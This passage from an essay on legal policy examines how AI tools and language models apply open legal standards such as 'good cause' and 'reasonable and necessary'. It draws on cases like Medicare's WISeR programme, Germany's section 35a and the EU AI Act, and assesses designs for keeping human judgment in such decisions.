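| Treatments planned for WISeR but left out | −2% | +5% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so doctors in the six states were probably not cutting back on everything. This suggests that WISeR caused most of the fall in the treatments it covered. The effect weakened between the first and second quarters. The data included patients outside Medicare, to whom WISeR does not apply, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

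This is much better evidence than a count of refusals because it shows what probably would have happened without the programme. But the other states had no comparable review of most of these treatments, by people or by machines. The study therefore measures the effect of requiring approval at all, including delays, paperwork and doctors' decisions not to request it. Hospitals in Washington reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Neprash and Barnett also could not tell whether the treatments that patients missed would have been wasteful. Since the legal test is whether each treatment was reasonable and necessary, a fall in the total cannot show whether the companies applied it well.

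Congress has argued about who should apply the standard. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled. CMS may be right that the criteria are unchanged, but when a standard is open, changing who applies it can affect results as much as changing the criteria would.

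### Cases with thinner evidence

In 2023, an Iowa school district had to comply with a new state law against school library books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the district used ChatGPT to screen books so that staff would not have to review each one. Unlike the IRS and CMS, the district gave words from the statute directly to a general-purpose language model.

The phrase is less open than it sounds, because Iowa's criminal code defines "sex act" in anatomical detail. But it remained unclear how explicit a passage has to be to count as depicting one. A novel might imply a rape in a single sentence, or end a scene at the bedroom door and resume the next morning. A person reading the passage can at least compare it with the definition, while a model given only a title has to rely on whatever its training data contained about the book, including reviews and complaints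 from people who wanted it banned. The district could have checked the book and overruled any answer, but it had turned to ChatGPT to avoid that work. The case is a clear example of people leaving a legal classification to a model. It provides little evidence about the model's accuracy, which can't be checked without reading the books.

The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, uses a language model in handling cases. In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) report that the system covers 85 steps in the process and almost all civil and commercial cases. They credit it with notable gains in efficiency but criticise it for "mechanical consistency". They support the criticism with research on other AI systems, including Posner and Saran's experiment with GPT-4o, and give no measurements from the court. We would need to know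 how much the court's judgments on similar facts varied before and after it adopted the system, and how often its judges reject the model's proposals. Without that information, the Shenzhen system is evidence that a large court will use a language model in its ordinary work, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect on judicial discretion.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which critics of automated government often cite, is weak evidence about open terms because it did not interpret a vague standard. Between 2015 and 2019, the government claimed debts from welfare recipients by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, although the law based their benefits on what they actually earned each fortnight. The calculation was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt shows how much harm a government can do by automating a wrong formula and leaving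 people to disprove the result.

### Who settled the meaning

The three systems with known legal terms and procedures differ in who settled the open language and who could depart from the result.

| System | Who settled most of the meaning | Who could depart from the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Tax Assistant | IRS staff who wrote the questions, and users who answered them | An auditor or a court, at the taxpayer's risk |
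| WISeR | CMS and its regional contractors, in the coverage criteria | A clinician before a refusal, or an appeal body after treatment |
| Iowa library review | Legislators who defined "sex act", and then ChatGPT | School staff willing to read the book |

If the argument about ambiguity collapse is right, a language model will pick one reading of an open term without anyone noticing. Only the Iowa case closely resembles this, and there the legislature had already supplied most of the definition. In the tax and Medicare systems, people decided most of what the open terms mean in advance. Medicare's contractors at least do this in public, by publishing drafts of their local criteria and inviting comments. The IRS does not include the tool's answers in the official bulletin on which taxpayers may rely, so its questions can shape how millions of people understand the law without becoming a legal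 position that someone can contest.

The tax tool is also the closest thing in use to a microdirective, since it gives a particular person a clear instruction before they act. But unlike the citizens in Casey and Niblett's account, the salesman cannot rely on that instruction. It gives him the certainty of a rule only until an auditor applies the standard.

All three systems let a person depart from the system's answer, but this helps only if the case reaches someone with the authority to do so. The parents who report a tax-free scholarship will probably never meet an auditor. The patient whose doctor abandons a request never reaches an appeal body, and the resident who stays in Canada never speaks to a border officer. An agency that counted only its officials' decisions would miss all of these people. To find them, it would have to survey people who used the tool and then did nothing.

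WISeR would suit an experiment on whether AI narrows an open term. CMS could randomly assign requests to three groups: the companies, paid as they are now; clinicians who use the same software for a fixed fee; and clinicians who work for a fixed fee without it. An independent panel could then judge a sample of the requests without knowing who had reviewed them. A difference between the first two groups would come mainly from the way CMS pays the companies, and a difference between the last two from the software. If the software narrowed the standard, reviewers who used it would refuse more of the requests that divided the panel than those who didn't, but the groups would agree about the clear ones.

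## Legal limits and designs meant to keep open terms open

The American tax and Medicare agencies turned open terms into narrower questions before their software handled a case. German law instead forbids fully automating some decisions that require judgment. Others have proposed designs that let software help with such decisions but leave a person to choose how to interpret the open terms.

### The German limit on automated decisions

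Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An authority has discretion where, for example, it "may" accept a late application. A *margin of assessment* is an authority's freedom to judge whether an open term applies, with only limited review by the courts. Examiners who grade a state examination have this freedom.

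Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write in *Germany* (2026) that one aim of section 35a was to make the legislature, rather than the administration, choose which procedures are suitable for automation. They found only a few examples in practice, such as vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. The provision for fee notices (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) repeats the section's condition about discretion and margins of assessment. Parliament amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change section 35a (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, 2026).

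The limit leaves out many open terms. German courts usually decide for themselves what an open term requires, which leaves the authority no margin of assessment, even when reasonable people disagree about the term. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of "prevailing public interest". Some scholars would read section 35a as barring machines from applying these terms too, but its legislative history does not support that reading. For example, broadcasters must exempt an applicant from the broadcasting fee in a "special case of hardship". "Must" rules out discretion, and if the courts fully review decisions about hardship, the wording seems to let a machine refuse the exemption.

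An authority may also be able to remove its own discretion. Suppose a statute says that an office "may" accept late applications, and an internal guideline tells staff to accept them after a hospital stay and refuse all others. The staff no longer have a choice to make, so the office could argue that automating the decision would remove no discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call such guidelines a borderline case of permissible automation. If courts allow it, an office could satisfy section 35a by issuing such a guideline before it installs the software.

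If an authority automates a decision without permission, the decision is unlawful but probably not void, and a court may disregard the error as merely formal. If the decision required discretion that nobody exercised, its substance is defective too, and it may be void.

### Looser rules for tax and benefits

The German tax code allows fully automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official steps in when risk-management software flags a tax return, when a random check selects it, or when the taxpayer requests a human review in a special section of the form. A German counterpart of the car salesman with the MBA could use that section to explain why he wanted the degree, but only if he realised that his case was uncertain. The American questionnaire has no question about his reasons. The criteria for flagging a return are confidential, so tax evaders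 can't use them to learn where the limits lie.

The law on social benefits uses the same general wording as the tax code but does not specify how a person can ask for an official. It does not exclude open terms, so a machine could apply a term like "good cause" if nothing about the case seemed to require a person. Authorities that automate must still consider relevant facts that the automatic process would miss, and a confusing letter could be such a fact. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the restriction in section 35a. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings with a person.

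These rules can adapt as the technology improves, which Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider an advantage. The rules' weakness is that somebody has to notice that a case is unusual. Section 35a avoids this problem by excluding a whole type of decision in advance.

German law sets few limits on software that only assists an official. EU data-protection law is somewhat stricter. In principle it prohibits decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores. The court treated the score itself as an automated decision where a bank relied heavily on it to refuse a loan. One commentator objected that it is easier to prove that no human took part than to prove that a human followed the score too closely.

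### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use, regardless of how open or precise the law they apply is. A system is *high-risk* if its provider intends it to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. So is a system intended to help authorities decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. Courts may use high-risk systems, but providers have to manage their risks, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and a human must make the final decision. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks, so a tool that sorts incoming documents might avoid duties that would apply to one that suggests whether harm is "irreparable".

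An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, it may be hard to tell who has them when a judge asks a general chatbot a question, as Newsom did, because its provider did not build it for courts.

Neither the AI Act nor section 35a has a test for whether lawmakers left a term open on purpose, and an official could seldom tell from the text anyway.

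### Whether generated reasons are enough

Courts normally have to give reasons for their decisions, and this duty might limit automation even without a special law on AI. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. In his view, even a statistical system that is accurate overall cannot supply one, because it produces correlations. He would therefore allow AI to support a judge's reasoning but not replace it.

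One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of the risk that an offender would commit another crime, but required them to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. The objection about correlations applies less strongly to a language model than to a risk score, which gives a defendant no reasoning to dispute. A model could quote the confusing sentence in an office's letter, explain why the mistake does or doesn't amount to good cause, and answer the opposing view. In the accident case, GPT-5 similarly addressed the losing side's main precedent. If the duty to give reasons exists so that the loser can contest the decision and a higher court can review it, generated reasons could satisfy a large part of that duty.

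But writing reasons also tests a decision, because a judge who cannot write a convincing refusal may change their mind. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study by Liu and Li of a court in Shenzhen, where judges reached a decision first and then had a language model justify it. The generated arguments always supported the judges' initial views, so the judges gave up this check on their decisions and could easily overlook mistakes.

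De Oliveira's requirement that a human write the reasons excludes generated text by definition, so it needs a separate defence. Judges already sign opinions that their clerks have drafted, and the South African arbitrator's award survived although his assistant had drafted it. It seems more important that somebody compares the readings, adopts the reasons and takes responsibility for them. A judge could do that with a generated draft, but the document would be identical if the judge signed it unread.

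Since 1976, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has excused authorities from giving reasons for some decisions that they issue with the help of machines. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that commentators now consider this exception unnecessary, given current technology. But because reasons have become easy to produce, they are weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case.

### Showing several readings

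The proposed designs are easiest to compare on one borderline case, the applicant who misread a confusing letter and needs "good cause" for applying late.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a model should show several readings side by side, with a brief reason for each and the points on which they differ. The official handling the file might see three readings: the application should be accepted because the mistake was honest, it should be refused because nothing prevented the applicant from applying on time, or it should be accepted only if the office's own wording caused the mistake. The official could switch between the model's best guess and the alternatives, or request a stricter or more lenient reading. Developers could also train models to ask a question before answering, such as what the letter said.

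Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no test of this design. Coan and Surden's experiment showed that models can describe several views on request, but it did not measure what readers do with them. An official in a hurry might choose the first reading on every file. Researchers could vary the order of the readings to test whether it affects decisions, and check whether officials' written reasons address the rejected readings.

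### Looking for inconsistent verdicts

Another design comes from content moderation, where companies decide which posts break their policies. The model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people responsible for the policy. In the benefits office, the paraphrases might require a "good cause", a "sound reason" and an "adequate excuse". A hospital stay would probably pass under all three. The misread letter might pass under two and fail under the third, and an official would then decide.

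Gur-Arieh and colleagues give no figures on how well this works, and the experiments on rewording cast doubt on it. Older models often changed their answers for reasons specific to each model, which would send clear cases to officials. Newer models are steadier, so they might refuse the misread letter under every paraphrase and never flag it. Suppose that 1,000 late applications include 100 on which experienced officials would disagree. If the system flags 60 of those and 90 of the clear ones, officials must read 150 files, and the software still decides 40 borderline cases alone. An office could measure both error rates by first having a panel of officials judge a sample.

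In content moderation, an inconsistent verdict is also a sign that the policy needs clearer wording. Treating inconsistency this way suits a company's own rules, such as the AI principles that He and colleagues rewrote, better than it suits a statute.

### Comparing cases instead of applying a definition

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe an idea they call speculative, a system that reasons from past examples as a common-law judge does. Suppose the office once accepted an application from someone whose letter it had sent to an old address, and refused one from someone who had left the letter unopened. The model would have to identify which case the misread letter resembles more and explain why. The office contributed to the mistake, as in the first case, but the applicant had the letter in time, as in the second. This comparison leads the official to ask whether the office's share in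 the mistake matters. A definition might have settled that question without anyone noticing.

Nobody seems to have tested this design on an open legal term. Related experiments had mixed results. Precedents had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's study, but GPT-4o followed the precedent closely in the war-crimes case. The design's effect would also depend heavily on who chose the examples. If the system added its own decisions to the collection, an early refusal could shape all later decisions. Courts face the same danger, which is why the US Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts to turn its standards into rules.

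### Interfaces for judges

Nielsen and colleagues attribute the problems with judges' use of chatbots partly to the chat window, which shows one answer from one model, so judges don't see how much the answers vary. As an alternative, they demonstrate ChainForge, a free research tool that sends many versions of a question to several models at once and saves the dated results.

They tried it on Newsom's question about whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. In March 2025 they asked two models ten times each.

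| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

Bard had answered "it depends" when Newsom asked it, but Google had replaced Bard by the time he published his opinion. The table shows that the two models disagreed, but a judge who had asked only one of them, even ten times, would have thought the question fairly settled.

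For *Deleon*, Nielsen and colleagues generated thirty new definitions of "physically restrained" and used an algorithm to match sentences with similar wording and position. One display highlights what the answers share, and it supported Newsom's "common core". Another fades the repeated words to make the differences stand out, which would be more useful for a borderline case. For the misread letter, the second display might show that only some answers address whether the office's wording was at fault. The choice of display therefore affects whether a term looks settled or open.

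Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated these tools themselves and report no trial with judges. They cite experiments in which a related tool that makes less important words paler helped people read up to 30% faster, sometimes with better comprehension. Reading a document faster is a different task from choosing between two readings of a statute, so those results are weak evidence that the tools would help judges with open terms.

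They also warn that judges may consult a model mainly in hard cases, when their own view is weakest and they are least able to check its answer. They offer this as a hypothesis, with some support from a finding that child-protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were unsure. Seeing any answer can also pull a person's judgment towards it. In an experiment they cite, an arbitrary number influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did. They therefore object to the advice of Waldon and colleagues that judges ask a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides. The same worry applies to showing several readings side by side. Judges could write down a provisional view before looking, but the Shenzhen judges also decided first, then used the model to confirm their decision. It might help to ask the model only for the case against the provisional view, though this would need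 testing too.

### What the designs would protect

Showing the official several readings does the most for moral learning, provided the official thinks about them. But Shiffrin's argument is mainly about citizens, who would benefit only if the office showed them the readings too. If a refusal explained the lenient reading and why the official rejected it, the applicant could challenge those reasons, but this openness would also weaken protection against evasion.

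None of these designs restores a legislature's compromise. Suppose half the legislators wanted "good cause" to cover honest mistakes, the other half did not, and they agreed to let a tribunal decide case by case. An official who sees both readings on a screen still has to choose one, and the legislators did not agree to let that official choose. Comparing cases comes closest to the compromise if the examples are the tribunal's own decisions, because the losing side can argue that the next case is different. Where it applies, a legal limit such as section 35a can protect the compromise better by keeping the decision with the body the legislators chose.

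Because lawmakers cannot foresee every relevant fact, a person needs to be able to notice one that nobody listed. Sending cases to an official when the model's verdicts are inconsistent helps only if the model received that fact. If the form has no space for the wording of the letter, the model will give the same refusal for every paraphrase, and no one will look at the file.

### Delay, uneven treatment and review in name only

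The offices that most want AI often have the fewest staff to spare for borderline cases. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a draft law on AI in Germany's migration offices, opens by stating that applications keep rising and that many offices lack the staff to decide them within a reasonable time. Any design that returns cases to officials will add to these delays, and an applicant who needs a residence permit or a benefit may prefer a quick decision to a carefully considered one.

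The draft also criticizes administrative practice as inconsistent. Keeping a term open allows some inconsistency to continue, because two officials who see the same readings of "good cause" may choose differently. Published decisions and appeals can reduce these differences over time, but they don't help an applicant refused in the first month.

Human review can also become a formality. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising the discretion the law gives them and accept whatever the algorithm recommends. There is some evidence of this from Poland, where job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Many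 clerks probably never considered a change, because they had little time for each person and some feared that their supervisors would question it, though the low figure could also mean that the software was usually right.

Reviewers can also miss errors even when they look. Most of the lawyers who certified the *Catala* code missed the planted error. An agency could test its own staff the same way by adding a few files with plainly wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

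More overrides do not always mean better decisions. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which only about one judge in ten outperformed an algorithm that predicted reoffending. Researchers can check such predictions against what defendants later did, but no later event will show whether misreading a letter was good cause. To test whether reviewers were using their own judgment on an open term, an agency would have to give them the same borderline files with opposite recommendations. If reviewers accepted a file when the software recommended acceptance and refused it when the software recommended refusal, the recommendation would be determining how the term was read, even though an official had signed every decision.
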